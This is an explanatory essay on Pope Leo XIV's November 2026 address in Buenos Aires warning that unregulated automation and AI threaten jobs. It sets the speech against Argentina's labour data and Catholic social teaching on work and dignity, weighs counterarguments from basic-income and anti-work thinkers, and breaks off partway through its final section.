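# Pope Leo XIV's warning in Argentina about unregulated AI, jobs and workers' dignity (November 2026)

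## The visit, the pope and the Argentine setting

On 9 November 2026 Pope Leo XIV spoke at the Pontifical Catholic University of Argentina (UCA) in Buenos Aires to workers, employers, trade unionists and members of popular movements, which organise poor and informal workers such as waste pickers and small farmers. He warned that unregulated artificial intelligence and automation could put "tantos puestos de trabajo" (so many jobs) at risk, a phrase quoted in NoticiasNet's *León XIV alertó sobre los riesgos de la IA en el trabajo* (2026). He repeated the warning on X and asked governments to make access to work a priority, according to Open Magazine's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Against Unregulated AI Threatening Jobs and Workers' Dignity* (2026). Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has spent almost three years shrinking the state and removing regulations.

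### The journey

Buenos Aires was the second stage of a trip to Uruguay, Argentina and Peru from 6 to 17 November, Leo's first to Latin America as pope and his longest anywhere. He began in Uruguay, where his route included Montevideo, Paysandú and Florida, and was due in Buenos Aires on the afternoon of 8 November, the day before his speech on work. The Holy See's official programme, *Apostolic Journey of the Holy Father to Uruguay, Argentina and Peru* (2026), lists a welcome that evening at the Casa Rosada, the presidential palace, followed by a visit to President Milei and a meeting with the country's authorities.

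In September, Michael Haynes reported the rest of the plan in The Catholic Herald's *Full schedule for Pope Leo’s trip to South America*. On 9 November, Leo was to visit a centre for people with disabilities and say Mass outdoors before going to UCA. The next day he was to fly to Córdoba, in central Argentina, for another Mass and a meeting with clergy, then return to the capital for an evening vigil with young people. On 11 November he was to visit a Buenos Aires prison and the shrine of Our Lady of Luján, Argentina's patron, before leaving for Lima. Of the three countries on the trip, he was to spend the most time in Peru.

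Before Leo XIV, the last pope to visit Argentina was John Paul II, who came in 1982 and 1987. ABC Color's *La visita de León XIV a Argentina será la primera* (2026) puts the gap at almost 40 years, even though the pope was an Argentine for twelve of them. Francis, formerly archbishop of Buenos Aires, left for Rome in 2013 for the conclave that elected him and died in 2025 without returning. Nicole Winfield of the Associated Press writes in ABC News' *Pope to retrace missionary footsteps in Peru and finally visit Argentina* (2026) that Francis had been a divisive figure at home and apparently did not want to give whichever party was in power the political benefit of a papal visit. This is an inference about his motives, but it is consistent with his staying away under four presidents from both the left and the right.

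Leo accepted the risk that Francis seems to have avoided. Argentines will hear anything a pope says about wages or jobs in Buenos Aires as a comment on the government in power, even if he doesn't name it. Open Magazine described Leo's remarks as directed at Milei and the country's political leadership.

### Leo XIV and his name

Pope Leo XIV was born Robert Prevost in Chicago in 1955. He studied mathematics at university and joined the Augustinians, a Catholic religious order. He spent two decades in Peru as a priest and bishop and holds Peruvian citizenship. According to ABC News, he led the diocese of Chiclayo in northern Peru from 2014 to 2023, when Pope Francis called him to the Vatican to run the office that deals with bishops. He became the first pope from the United States when the cardinals elected him on 8 May 2025.

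Leo had first raised the subject he took up at UCA eighteen months earlier, two days after his election, when he told the cardinals why he had chosen his name. He had several reasons, he said, but the main one was Leo XIII, who had answered the first great industrial revolution with the letter *Rerum novarum*. He said the Church now had to apply the same teaching to another industrial revolution and to developments in artificial intelligence, which raised new problems for human dignity, justice and labour.

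### From *Rerum novarum* to *Magnifica humanitas*

Catholic social teaching is the Church's doctrine on economic and political life. Popes have developed it mostly through encyclicals, which are formal teaching letters. Leo XIII issued the first social encyclical, *Rerum novarum* ("Of new things"), on 15 May 1891. At the time, factory workers in Europe and North America had long hours and little legal protection, and socialists were proposing to end private ownership of land and capital. He rejected that proposal and defended private property. He also defended workers' right to form associations and held that the state must protect people who cannot protect themselves.

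Leo XIII's argument about wages still matters for a dispute about technology and jobs. He held that a wage must be enough to support a frugal and well-behaved worker, and that an employer who pays less does wrong even if the worker has signed a contract. Economic liberals of the time would have said that any wage is just if both sides freely agree to it. Leo XIII replied that labour is personal, since a worker's strength belongs to the worker, but also necessary, since most people have no other way to stay alive. If it were only personal, a worker could accept any wage or none. But someone who takes a starvation wage for fear of something worse has not agreed freely in the sense that justice requires.

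Later popes marked anniversaries of *Rerum novarum* by applying it to new conditions. Pius XI did so in 1931, during the Depression. John Paul II wrote about work in *Laborem exercens* (1981), describing it as a share in God's creation. Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* ("Magnificent humanity"), on 15 May 2026, the letter's 135th anniversary (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The Vatican published it on 25 May.

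The new letter concerns the protection of the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. A guide from the Vatican's department for human development, also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, outlines its chapters. Leo frames the letter with two biblical building projects. The Tower of Babel represents a civilisation whose only principle is technical progress, and the reconstruction of Jerusalem represents one that treats progress as an instrument. He begins with the method of social teaching and then sets out its principles. In the third chapter, on technology and power, he values invention as a form of human creativity but denies that AI, which has no experiences or feelings, should take over responsibility from people. In the fourth, on truth, work and freedom, he warns that work loses its human and relational value once efficiency becomes the dominant criterion. The fifth is about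 war and the automation of life-and-death decisions, and a spiritual conclusion follows. Employment is one of several themes in the encyclical, but it was the reason for the meeting at UCA.

Four terms from this tradition recur in what Leo says about jobs. One is human dignity, the worth every person has simply by being a person, whatever they produce or earn. In his UCA address, Leo XIV (2026, *Viaggio Apostolico in Argentina*) called it the first and most fundamental principle of the Church's social doctrine, and concluded from it that the economy must serve the person, not the reverse.

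The common good is the set of social conditions that let all people and groups flourish, not only a majority. Higher national income alone does not secure it, because a country can grow richer while people in one region or trade lose their livelihoods.

Subsidiarity is the principle that larger bodies should support smaller ones in what they can do, without taking it over. Pius XI gave the classic statement of it in 1931. Under this principle, the state should not absorb the tasks of families, unions and local associations. Larger bodies must also help when smaller ones cannot cope, so both supporters and opponents of bigger government appeal to it.

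The social function of property is the doctrine that private ownership is legitimate but carries duties to others. It rests on an older idea called the universal destination of goods, that God meant the earth's resources for everyone's use. On this view, ownership is a good way to look after things, but owners still answer to other people for how they use what they own.

Argentines know some of this vocabulary from politics as well as from church. Juan Perón, who first became president in 1946, borrowed heavily from Catholic social teaching, and his 1949 constitution stated that private property has a social function. A military government annulled that constitution in 1956, but Perón's movement survived and is still the main opposition to Milei, who has called social justice an aberration. A pope who uses the Church's ordinary terms in Buenos Aires is therefore using words that Peronists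 regard as their own.

### Milei's programme and the labour market

Milei, a libertarian economist, took office in December 2023, a year in which consumer prices rose 211%. He blamed inflation on the central bank printing money to cover the government's deficit, and argued that prices would keep rising until the deficit was eliminated. He devalued the peso by about half, cut the number of ministries by about half, halted most public works, and reduced energy and transport subsidies. He also began deregulating much of the economy, believing that private firms would invest and hire once the state interfered less.

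He has largely done what he promised on the budget. *Matriz de indicadores económicos de la Argentina* (2026), a summary by the foreign ministry's economic research centre (CEI), shows a surplus of 0.6% of GDP before interest payments and 0.2% after in the first quarter of 2026. Public debt stood at 73.4% of GDP.

Inflation is far lower than when President Javier Milei took office but still high by the standards of most countries. Three days after the pope's speech, the national statistics institute, INDEC, reported that consumer prices rose 2.2% in October 2026 and 33.1% over twelve months. At October's rate, prices would rise about 30% in a year. Punto Biz's *La inflación en octubre fue del 2,2% y acumuló 26,3%* (2026) reported that the October figure was higher than September's 1.9% and the 1.8% to 2.1% that private consultancies had expected. Housing and utilities rose the most, by 4.2%.

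Growth draws the strongest criticism. CIFRA (2026), a research centre with ties to the CTA union federation, calculated from INDEC's monthly index that economic activity in mid-2026 was only 0.4% above its level of February 2025, and about 1% above the last quarter of 2017. The centre is not neutral in this debate, but the index it used is official. CIFRA also found a marked split between industries that have grown and those that have shrunk, so the national average is a poor guide to what has happened to any particular group of workers.

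The latest official employment figures cover the second quarter of 2026. Unemployment was 7.9%, up 0.1 percentage points from the previous quarter, and 45% of workers had informal jobs, according to ABC Color's *El desempleo en Argentina subió al 7,9 % en el segundo trimestre* (2026). Informal jobs are unregistered and lack the contributions and legal protection that come with registered employment. An estimated 1.1 million people were unemployed in the 31 urban areas surveyed. Punto Biz's *El desempleo avanzó 0,1 puntos en el segundo trimestre* (2026) reports a projection of about 1.8 million for the whole country.

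| Official labour indicator | Second quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed, as a share of people working or seeking work | 7.6% | 7.9% |
| Working or seeking work, as a share of the whole population | 48.1% | 48.9% |
| Employed, as a share of the whole population | 44.5% | 45.0% |
| Informal, as a share of the employed | 43.2% | 45.0% |

Unemployment had already been 7.9% in the first quarter of 2025, before it dipped, according to figures from Noticias del 6. It then rose back to that level even though a larger share of the population had a job than a year before, because the share looking for one grew faster.

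The 45% rate of informality is the highest since the series began in 2023, according to El Ancasti's *El desempleo en Argentina subió al 7,9% en el segundo trimestre*. Multiplying it by the employment rate gives a rough estimate for the whole population. Over a year, formal jobs fell from just over 25 to just under 25 for every hundred residents, while informal jobs rose from about 19 to about 20. The changes are small and come from a sample survey, but on these figures all of the net gain in employment was informal. The unemployment rate doesn't reflect this shift, since someone who loses a factory job and starts collecting cardboard for resale counts as employed.

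On the day of the speech, Correo's *Privar a una persona del trabajo es herir su dignidad* (2026) reported a much larger figure from CEPA, an Argentine think tank: 465,811 registered private-sector jobs lost under Milei. This count is unofficial and covers Milei's whole term, while the table covers one year, but both indicate a loss of formal work. Neither is evidence about AI, because neither separates jobs lost to software from those lost to cheaper imports or a cancelled road contract.

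## What Leo said at the Catholic University of Argentina and on X

Leo spoke to trade unionists and employers at UCA on the afternoon of 9 November, in an auditorium in Puerto Madero, the redeveloped docks of Buenos Aires. A few hours earlier he had said Mass outdoors for a crowd that Lejtman puts at more than two million (*El mensaje del papa León XIV en la UCA*, 2026). The auditorium was full more than an hour before he arrived. According to Kathpress' *Papst an Gewerkschafter und Unternehmer*, the meeting started late because he had first met survivors of sexual abuse in the Church.

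The archbishop of Buenos Aires, Jorge García Cuerva, welcomed Leo, and Dante Braida, the bishop of La Rioja, introduced the people in the hall. A teacher from the indigenous Guaraní people also spoke before him, as Moreno reported in *El Papa habló del “drama” del desempleo* (2026). Leo's address lasted a little over fifteen minutes. The audience interrupted it several times with applause and gave him a standing ovation at the end.

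El Litoral's *El papa León XIV ante el mundo del trabajo* (2026) and Kathpress both put the audience at about 1,000. Diario Junio's *En la UCA, León XIV reivindicó la justicia social* (2026) gives "more than 700", which is consistent with that figure. Leo opened by greeting workers and employers, members of trade unions and popular movements, and UCA's teachers and other academics. He greeted two churchmen by their offices but no politician, and none of these three accounts reports that Milei attended.

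### The address to the authorities on 8 November

Leo had spoken in front of Milei the evening before, at the Palacio Libertad, a cultural centre. Milei also gave a speech there, and Minuto Uno's *Discurso completo de Javier Milei y el papa León XIV* covers both speeches. Muñoz (2026), in *León XIV pidió una oportunidad para la unión nacional*, reports that Leo asked Argentina's political leaders to look after democracy, respect differences and exercise power as a service. He also talked about work, poverty, education, natural resources and the challenges of AI.

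Much of the speech was about how Argentines argue. Leo asked them to be careful with words in public debate, look for consensus and respect dissent, as De Vedia reported in *El discurso completo de León XIV en el Palacio Libertad* (2026). He also spoke about pensioners, disabled people and universities, condemned corruption and rejected abortion. Milei has vetoed bills to spend more on pensions, disability and universities, but he opposes abortion, so both the government and its opponents had something to quote. In *El Papa en el Palacio Libertad* (2026), Rosemberg describes each political camp picking out what was closest to its own position. El Destape's *Qué dijo el papa León XIV en el Palacio Libertad* (2026) presented the speech as aimed at several of Milei's policies.

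Leo's most disputed remark was that the economy must serve the person, and not the person the economy. The audience at the Palacio Libertad applauded it loudly, and according to Kathpress it set off a controversy in Argentina. Leo repeated it at UCA the next day, again to loud applause.

### Work, exploitation and the person

Leo XIV began his UCA address with music, which had been part of the welcome. Just as music lifts the soul to God, he said, work invites people to take part in what God has made. He took this from John Paul II's *Laborem exercens*. Leo concluded that work builds society through everyone's contribution and is not an instrument of conflict. Marxists have argued that workers and owners have inherently opposed interests. Leo, who was speaking to both groups, denied this at the start.

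Leo said that where "the dominance of a few is the law", work turns into exploitation and workers are valued only for their efficiency. He named no company, industry or government. In the Spanish text in Perfil's *El discurso completo del Papa ante empresarios* (2026), he adds that the reasoning of a few seems to prevail at a time of deep changes to work.

This part of the address was as much about the environment as about wages. Leo referred to the ecological crisis and to *Laudato si'*, the 2015 encyclical in which Francis treated damage to nature and harm to the poor as parts of one problem. He then quoted *Magnifica Humanitas*, which says a change is not true progress if it makes some people better off by degrading ecosystems, moving the costs onto more vulnerable communities or endangering the living conditions of future generations. El Litoral left out the words about ecosystems, which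 makes the sentence look like a remark about economic inequality alone. The test could apply to automation, since a firm may keep the savings while a town loses the wages, but Leo did not say so at this point.

Leo then said that every kind of work is done by a person and should help that person to develop fully. From this he derived the line about the economy that he had used the day before. He conceded that it "may seem theoretical", but said it had been central to Catholic social teaching since Leo XIII, who wanted to end conflict between employers and workers. Leo also defended private property. He said it carries a duty to reduce structural inequality and to think of future generations, Kathpress reports.

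He used stronger language about unemployment, calling it "an authentic drama" for the people who go through it. He said that depriving someone of work is a serious wound to their dignity as well as a loss of income.

Leo praised employers who risk their own money to create jobs, but warned them not to treat profit as the only measure of success. He held up Enrique Shaw as a model, an Argentine businessman who helped found UCA. Shaw died in 1962, and the Church is considering him for beatification, the step before sainthood. Leo called unions indispensable when they defend people without a voice, and asked them to reach out to informal workers.

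News reports arrange the second half of the address by theme and differ on its order. NoticiasNet places the warning about AI after the remarks to the unions. That order is plausible because Leo asked the unions to take account of the "profound transformations" in the world of work.

### The passage on AI

The passage is only a few sentences long. El Pregonero's *León XIV* (2026), a reprint of a report by the Holy See's news service, gives most of the wording in Spanish. Leo said that AI and unregulated automation "can put so many jobs at risk" and could seriously threaten "proper integral human development". He said that ethics must always govern technology, and that the algorithm cannot replace human discernment or the intrinsic value of the worker's presence and effort. According to NoticiasNet, he also said that public authorities must see to it that "this does not happen".

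Leo's statement about jobs is cautious. He said that AI "can" put them at risk, not that it has destroyed them or will do so. He gave no figure beyond "so many" and named no period, country or occupation. A rise in employment in a particular year would therefore not prove the statement wrong, and a government could not use it to judge how large a problem to prepare for.

The word usually translated as "unregulated", *desregulada*, is singular, so in ordinary Spanish usage it describes only automation. The English version on X, "#ArtificialIntelligence and unregulated automation", has the same construction. Headlines about "unregulated AI" apply the adjective to AI instead. This difference deserves little weight, since Leo went straight on to algorithms and ethics and evidently did not mean to exempt AI from rules. But he did not say that AI threatens jobs only when it is unregulated.

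*Desregulada* can also mean "deregulated", which suggests that somebody has removed existing rules. The English word "unregulated" doesn't carry that suggestion. Antonio L. Martínez, a computer scientist writing in Perfil's *El Papa también habla de algoritmos* (2026), describes the Milei government as betting on total deregulation as a competitive advantage. A listener in Buenos Aires could easily hear the pope's adjective as a comment on that policy.

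In either translation, Leo did not say which rules he wanted. A law on the safety of AI systems, a duty to consult unions before installing new software, and a higher cost for dismissing staff would all regulate automation, but they would help different people. Protection against dismissal, for example, does little for informal workers.

"Integral human development" is an older Catholic term. Paul VI used the idea in *Populorum progressio*, his 1967 encyclical on poor countries, to mean the development of each person and of the whole person, not economic growth alone. By using the term, Leo described a threat to more than employment. Someone who keeps a job but now follows a scheduling program's instructions all day might also count as harmed.

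The sentence on the algorithm drew the most attention, and La Nación's *Qué dijo el Papa León XIV sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) printed it directly under the headline. Its key word is "discernment", which in Catholic usage means a person's considered moral judgement of a particular case. If a company uses software to rank its staff by absences, a woman who missed work to nurse her father may come near the bottom. The program can count the days correctly, but Leo's point is that a person should judge whether it is right to dismiss her.

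"Cannot replace" is ambiguous, though. If it means that software is unable to replace workers, it fits badly with the warning that jobs are at risk. Kathpress translated it into German with *darf*, which makes it a prohibition. The algorithm must not replace human decisions, even if employers are able to let it. The phrase could also mean that software can do the task but cannot supply the value of a person's presence and effort. The last two readings are compatible with the warning about jobs, and Leo may well have meant both.

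The Spanish word translated here as "presence" is *presencialidad*, which means being somewhere in person rather than working or studying remotely. The idea applies easily to a nurse or a primary school teacher, whose patients and pupils gain from having a person in the room. It is harder to apply to a bookkeeper who puts in real effort but works from home and sends files to clients they have never met. Leo did not explain whether such work has less of the value he was describing.

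He also didn't specify what public authorities should prevent. "This" could mean the loss of jobs, the threat to human development or the replacement of human judgement. NoticiasNet interpreted his remarks as asking states to avoid a massive loss of jobs, although "massive" is the outlet's own word. El Pregonero reported that he asked them to ensure that technology doesn't bring new forms of exclusion. A government might have to slow automation to meet the first request, but it could meet the second by letting firms automate and helping displaced workers into other jobs.

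### Public policy, popular movements and polarisation

Leo was a little more specific about employment in general. He called governments' commitment "irreplaceable" and asked for stable policies that favour full employment and social inclusion. He wanted the economy, the market and the state to work together, each in a supporting role, for a just redistribution of opportunities. He did not mention redistributing income here, and in the passages these outlets quote he proposed no tax, fund, law or regulator.

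He then repeated a standard from *Magnifica Humanitas*, that access to work for everyone should be a priority objective and is a criterion for judging the human quality of a model of development. To meet this standard, a finance minister would have to show that people who want work can get it, and growth or a balanced budget would not be enough.

Leo also set limits on the state, appealing to subsidiarity. According to Kathpress, he said the state does not have to do everything itself but should keep its power to regulate for the common good. El Pregonero quotes him applying the same principle to business, saying that neither the state nor large corporations should absorb what local communities can do. Milei's supporters could agree with the limit on the state, but they would find it harder to accept the role he kept for regulation, or the idea that a corporation can crowd people out as a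 government can.

Leo praised waste pickers, small farmers and artisans as examples of people who organise from below, and endorsed the popular movements' demand for land, housing and work. He also recognised work that employment statistics mostly miss, including housework and the unpaid care of children in poor neighbourhoods.

Towards the end of the address, Leo hoped for a united Argentina that would overcome polarisation through "social friendship" and build peace on justice and dialogue, both at home and between countries. Social friendship is a central idea of *Fratelli tutti*, Francis's 2020 encyclical, which asks people to treat opponents as fellow members of one society. Leo asked his listeners to work together to put the principles of Catholic social teaching into practice. He finished by asking employers and unions to act on his opening claim that work is not an instrument of conflict.

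### The post on X

Leo also published parts of the address on X during the visit. *Pope Leo XIV Warns Against AI's Threat to Jobs and Human Dignity* (2026), the Indian newspaper The Sentinel's version of a news agency story, reproduces the English text on AI and work. That text follows the speech closely, but a few changes affect the meaning.

| Subject | Address at UCA, translated from Spanish | Post on X, in English |
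|---|---|---|
| Jobs at risk | "so many" | "countless" |
| What an algorithm cannot replace | Human discernment, or the intrinsic value of the worker's presence and effort | "human discernment or a worker's value" |
| Duty of public authorities | They must see to it that "this does not happen" | No equivalent sentence |
| Access to work for all | "must remain" a priority objective of public policies | "must be a high priority for public policies and economic processes" |

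The most important omission from the post is the sentence about public authorities. At UCA, Leo gave the state a duty to prevent something. In the post, he asked that access to work be a priority. This is a weaker demand because a government can give employment a high priority and still allow a technology that removes particular jobs.

The change from the worker's presence and effort to "a worker's value" may only be to save space, but it avoids the problem of the remote bookkeeper. It is also closer to the Church's view that people have worth whatever they produce, because it doesn't tie that worth to turning up and trying hard.

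The wording Lejtman quotes from the address, "must remain", implies that access to work is already a priority, whereas "must be" does not. Translation could explain both this difference and the use of "countless", which sounds like a larger number than the Spanish *tantos*.

Other posts repeated the test of progress from *Magnifica Humanitas* and the criticism of firms that treat profit as their only goal. In one, Leo called on business leaders to overturn a "technocratic mentality" through ethical investment. None of the posts that The Sentinel quotes mentions Argentina, its president or its government.

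### What the press attributed to him

Open Magazine and The Sentinel both presented Leo's remarks on AI as directed at Milei, with The Sentinel describing a strong caution to the president. Both support this with quotations from X, where Leo was writing for readers everywhere. El Litoral carried a story in which the news agency Noticias Argentinas introduced his sentence about public authorities as a clear message to the government. The Spanish phrase, *los poderes públicos*, covers legislatures, courts and local government as well as the president.

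The claim still has some basis. Leo spoke to Milei about AI, among many other things, on 8 November, and the following afternoon he spoke to employers and workers about what AI could do to jobs. He must have known how Argentines would take his appeal there for public intervention. But merging the two occasions suggests a direct rebuke that none of these quotations contains.

The Sentinel also reports Leo as warning that technology threatens "millions of livelihoods" and that mathematical models can never replicate human conscience, but the posts it quotes refer to "countless jobs" and "human discernment". Leo gave no estimate to support a figure in the millions. His sentence about discernment concerned who should make judgements at work, not whether a machine could ever reproduce conscience. The paper also says he addressed global financial institutions, but its quotations refer only to businesses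 and business leaders.

In his Perfil column, Martínez credits the pope with proposing regulatory frameworks, independent oversight and a wider distribution of technological power. These proposals go well beyond what Leo said about AI at UCA, where he named no overseer and did not say how to distribute power over technology. They more likely come from the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which has a chapter on technology and power, than from the speech.

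Leo is also associated with the claim that decisions about AI cannot be left to profit-driven companies or developers. The claim does not appear in the posts on X or in the AI passage as El Pregonero, NoticiasNet, El Litoral or Kathpress quote it, and it is unclear when or where it was first made. The address does discuss the dominance of a few, the danger of making profit the only criterion, and the limit on what large corporations should absorb. Together, these ideas could form an argument against leaving AI to the companies that build it, but Leo did not make that argument in any of the passages quoted from that afternoon.

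Leo's November warning can be confused with one he gave in September. Perfil's *El papa León XIV apoyó seis iniciativas* (2026) reported that he backed an international agenda on how automation affects employment, care work, young people and local areas, and warned against delegating to algorithms decisions that belong to human conscience. The September warning concerns whether a person or a program decides, which is a separate question from which people decide. For example, a company could have a person decide every dismissal and still not be accountable to anyone outside it, while a public agency could let software make its decisions on benefits.

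## Why losing a job is said to harm a person's dignity

Leo said at UCA that depriving people of work wounds their dignity, cancels their capacity to contribute to society and plunges them into social exclusion, according to the Spanish text in El Pregonero. He did not tie this to any one cause of unemployment, so his claim covers a clerk who loses a job to software as well as a welder whose factory has closed.

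His reasoning, including one step that he left out, runs roughly as follows:

1. Work is something that a person does with all their abilities, and it should help that person to develop fully.
2. People contribute to their society through work.
3. For most adults, a job is the main way to do both.
4. So people who lose their jobs and can't find others lose a way to develop and a way to contribute, as well as their wages.
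5. This loss wounds their dignity.

Leo XIV bases the claim that work develops the worker on his belief that work is a share in God's creation. People who don't believe in God can accept the claim too, because an apprentice electrician who learns to trace a fault becomes more patient and more capable. The claim plainly isn't true of every existing job, but in Perfil's text Leo says that work "must always" have this character, which makes it partly a standard that jobs can fail to meet. By this reasoning, someone who loses a job that taught them nothing and wore them out has lost less than the electrician would.

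The claim about contribution also has exceptions. In *Bullshit Jobs* (2018), the anthropologist David Graeber cited a YouGov poll in which 37% of British workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world.

Leo spoke of work, which is a much wider category than jobs, and left out the step connecting the two. An unemployed bricklayer can still build a wall for a neighbour or coach a children's football team, so it is an overstatement to say that unemployment "cancels" the capacity to contribute. It is more plausible that most people who lose a job find it hard to replace what the job gave them, which researchers can check.

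### The worker and the product

Leo's argument draws on John Paul II's *Laborem exercens* (1981), which distinguishes two senses of work. Work in the objective sense is what people do to the world, including the crops, goods and services they produce and the technology they use. Work in the subjective sense concerns the person doing it, who plans, makes decisions, and develops or is diminished as a result.

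John Paul II held that the dignity of work comes mainly from the fact that a person is doing it. A hospital cleaner's work therefore has as much dignity as a surgeon's, though the two jobs are very different in the objective sense and he accepted that people may rate them differently. He contrasted this view with that of the ancient world, where free men thought manual labour beneath them and left it to slaves. He pointed out that Jesus, whom Christians worship, spent most of his life at a carpenter's bench. He concluded that work is for the person and not the person for work, and Leo's line about the economy serving the person follows the same pattern.

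The distinction explains why a pope might object to a machine that does a job well. If a program answers an insurance company's customers faster and more accurately than the staff did, the work has improved in the objective sense. But it has stopped in the subjective sense, because nobody is learning to calm an angry caller or taking responsibility for a difficult claim. A manager who compares only cost and output will not notice this loss.

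Writing as microprocessors entered industry, John Paul II called technology an ally that makes work easier and often improves its results. He thought it could become almost an enemy if it took away workers' satisfaction and responsibility, put many of them out of their jobs or reduced them to the machine's slaves. These dangers go beyond unemployment, and in *Magnifica Humanitas* Leo likewise worries about people who keep their jobs but lose their skills and work under automated surveillance at a machine's speed.

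John Paul II believed that a person can become "more a human being" through work, but he didn't think work is always good for people. He also wrote about exploitation and forced labour in concentration camps. He therefore considered hard work a virtue but held that society has a duty to organise work so that it doesn't degrade the people who do it.

Leo builds on this in his encyclical, writing that work lets people use their abilities, support their families and build together what none of them could build alone. He calls it a normal path towards maturity and fulfilment. Shortly before the journey, he made the point more briefly, saying that the heart of the economy is work (Abel, 2026, *Definiciones de León XIV sobre el trabajo, la justicia social*).

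Leo is more careful in the encyclical, where he describes the harms of unemployment as a risk, than he was at UCA, where he spoke as if they always follow. In the encyclical he imagines a technically advanced society that employs only a small fraction of its people. Such a society, he writes, "risks exposing many to forced inactivity", without responsibility or daily tasks. Its people would become less developed even as its machines improved. He thinks insecure work is particularly hard on the young, because a job is also where they form an identity and make friends.

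### How inherent dignity can be wounded

Leo seems to say both that dignity doesn't depend on a job and that losing a job wounds it. He calls the idea that people must earn or justify their worth "particularly insidious". But if dignity is inherent, it is hard to see how a dismissal could damage it.

The encyclical resolves this by separating four senses of "dignity". The first two columns of the table below summarise Leo's definitions, and the third applies them to unemployment.

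| Sense of dignity | What it means | What losing a job can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | The worth of every human being simply by existing | Nothing |
| Social | A person's living conditions and the respect that society gives them | Reduce it, through poverty or contempt |
| Existential | How people see their own worth and the value of their life | Reduce it, through shame or a loss of purpose |
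| Moral | How people direct their choices and actions | Nothing directly, since losing a job is not a moral failing |

Leo says that nothing can diminish ontological dignity, but that the other aspects of dignity can rise or fall. At UCA he didn't specify which he meant. Social and existential dignity fit best, and on that reading the contradiction disappears. A man who has been out of work for two years may live worse, get less respect and think less of himself, while being worth as much as before.

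The harm can also be understood as a violation of dignity. A torturer violates a prisoner's dignity without reducing the prisoner's worth, and the act is wrong precisely because that worth is intact. A company that treats its staff as a cost to cut might violate their dignity in a similar but milder way. But a violation requires someone who acts wrongly. If a bakery closes because its customers have moved away, nobody has wronged the shop assistant, although she may still lose her purpose and her neighbours' respect. Leo seems to describe a wrong when he speaks of depriving a person of work, and a harm that may be nobody's fault when he calls unemployment a drama. He probably meant to cover both.

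Praising work could add to the injury, because people who have heard all their lives that work gives them dignity may feel more ashamed when they lose a job. Leo's insistence that nobody has to earn their worth addresses this problem, but the popular Spanish saying *el trabajo dignifica* (work dignifies) easily obscures it.

### Pay without a job, and work without pay

An insurance company might use an AI system to replace a woman who has answered its calls for twelve years, but agree to pay her full salary, with rises, for life. If a job is only a source of income, she is better off, since she has the same money and forty more free hours a week. On Leo's account, she has still lost her tasks and her colleagues, and customers no longer need her.

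How serious the harm is depends on what she does next. If she looks after her grandson and keeps the accounts of a neighbourhood kitchen, she is still working in John Paul II's sense, and it is hard to say what harm she has suffered. If she spends most days alone in front of the television and wishes she had somewhere to be, Leo's phrase about forced inactivity describes her well, even with the salary.

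It also matters whether she wanted to leave. Many call-centre workers would accept the offer immediately. A Catholic could reply that people are sometimes wrong about what is good for them. That is true, but it is harder to argue that she was wrong if she is still happy twenty years later.

An employer might buy a robot to replace a man who climbs into industrial tanks to scrape out toxic residue. Leo writes that it is "certainly desirable" for technology to relieve people of arduous, repetitive or dangerous tasks, but that protecting opportunities for employment must remain the general rule. So he would welcome the robot and want the man to have another job. He doesn't say whether the man would be worse off unemployed or still cleaning tanks if there were no other job.

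Evidence from Australia suggests that a bad job can be worse for mental health than unemployment. In *The psychosocial quality of work determines whether employment has benefits for mental health* (2011), Peter Butterworth and colleagues used seven waves of a national survey of 7,155 working-age people. They rated jobs by their demands, security, how much control workers had and whether the pay seemed fair. Mental health improved among people who moved from unemployment into a good job, but those who moved into the worst jobs fared worse than people who stayed unemployed. This fits John Paul II's warning that work can degrade people, but it counts against any claim that a job is always better for a person's dignity than none.

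John Paul II's idea of work included unpaid care as well as employment. He counted the toil of running a home and raising children as work, and complained that society and even families often fail to recognise it. He proposed family allowances or grants for mothers who devote themselves to it. By his reasoning, a father who leaves an office job to bring up his daughters loses no dignity. John Paul II assigned this role mainly to mothers, which many readers now reject, but his argument that care is work does not depend on who does it.

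Retirement also ends paid work, but people don't generally see a pension as an insult. John Paul II listed pensions among workers' rights, along with weekly rest and holidays. He defined unemployment as a lack of work for those who are capable of it, but many pensioners could still do their old jobs, so his definition doesn't fully distinguish unemployment from retirement. The clearer difference is that pensioners expected to stop working and other people think they have done their share. If that protects their dignity, part of the harm of unemployment must come from other people's expectations.

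### The basic-income objection

Supporters of a basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no duty to work, reject the idea that a society owes people jobs in particular. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs gave a well-known argument for this in *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991). He was replying to the American political philosopher John Rawls, who had suggested that people who surf all day should support themselves. Van Parijs argued that jobs are a scarce resource when many people want one and can't get it. People with good jobs hold more than an equal share of this resource, and part of their pay is a reward for holding it. He wanted the state to tax that part and divide it among everyone, surfers included. In his view, a state that favours people who want to work over people who don't is taking sides between two ideas of a good life.

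For Van Parijs, then, the call-centre worker with a lifelong salary has no complaint. He would consider it unjust to leave her without a fair share of society's resources.

Catholic social teaching favors work over financial help alone. Leo writes in the encyclical that financial help may be necessary in emergencies but cannot be the only response, because the goal is for each person to live with dignity through their own work. He had made the same point in *Dilexi te*, his 2025 letter on love for the poor. In a line quoted in Opus Dei's *10 frasi di papa Leone XIV sul lavoro* (2025), he says that the most important help for a poor person is a good job, in which they can develop their abilities.

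This argument leaves room for cash payments. John Paul II held that society has a duty to pay unemployment benefits because people have a right to life and subsistence. Leo's wording rules out money only as the *sole* response, which leaves room for a basic income alongside efforts to create jobs. Francis went further in 2020, when he suggested a universal basic wage for informal workers and argued in his book *Let Us Dream* that a basic income would let people refuse jobs that trap them in poverty. A basic income would also give some money to the parents for whom John Paul II wanted grants.

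The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow and concerns people who could contribute something to others but choose not to. Van Parijs thinks they have a claim to an equal share and that their way of life is none of the state's business. The Church would not let them starve, but it would say they are missing something they need. Whether a government should act on that judgement is a harder question, and quoting the encyclical won't settle it for someone who doesn't share the Church's view of human nature.

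### The case against work

Some philosophers think the problem is the praise of work. Bertrand Russell argued in *In Praise of Idleness* (1932) that the rich had long preached the virtue of labour to the workers who supported them. He thought that with modern machinery, four hours of work a day would be enough. In *The Problem with Work* (2011), the political theorist Kathi Weeks argues that people have come to treat employment as a moral duty and a measure of themselves, so they campaign for more and better jobs but rarely ask why work should take up so much of life.

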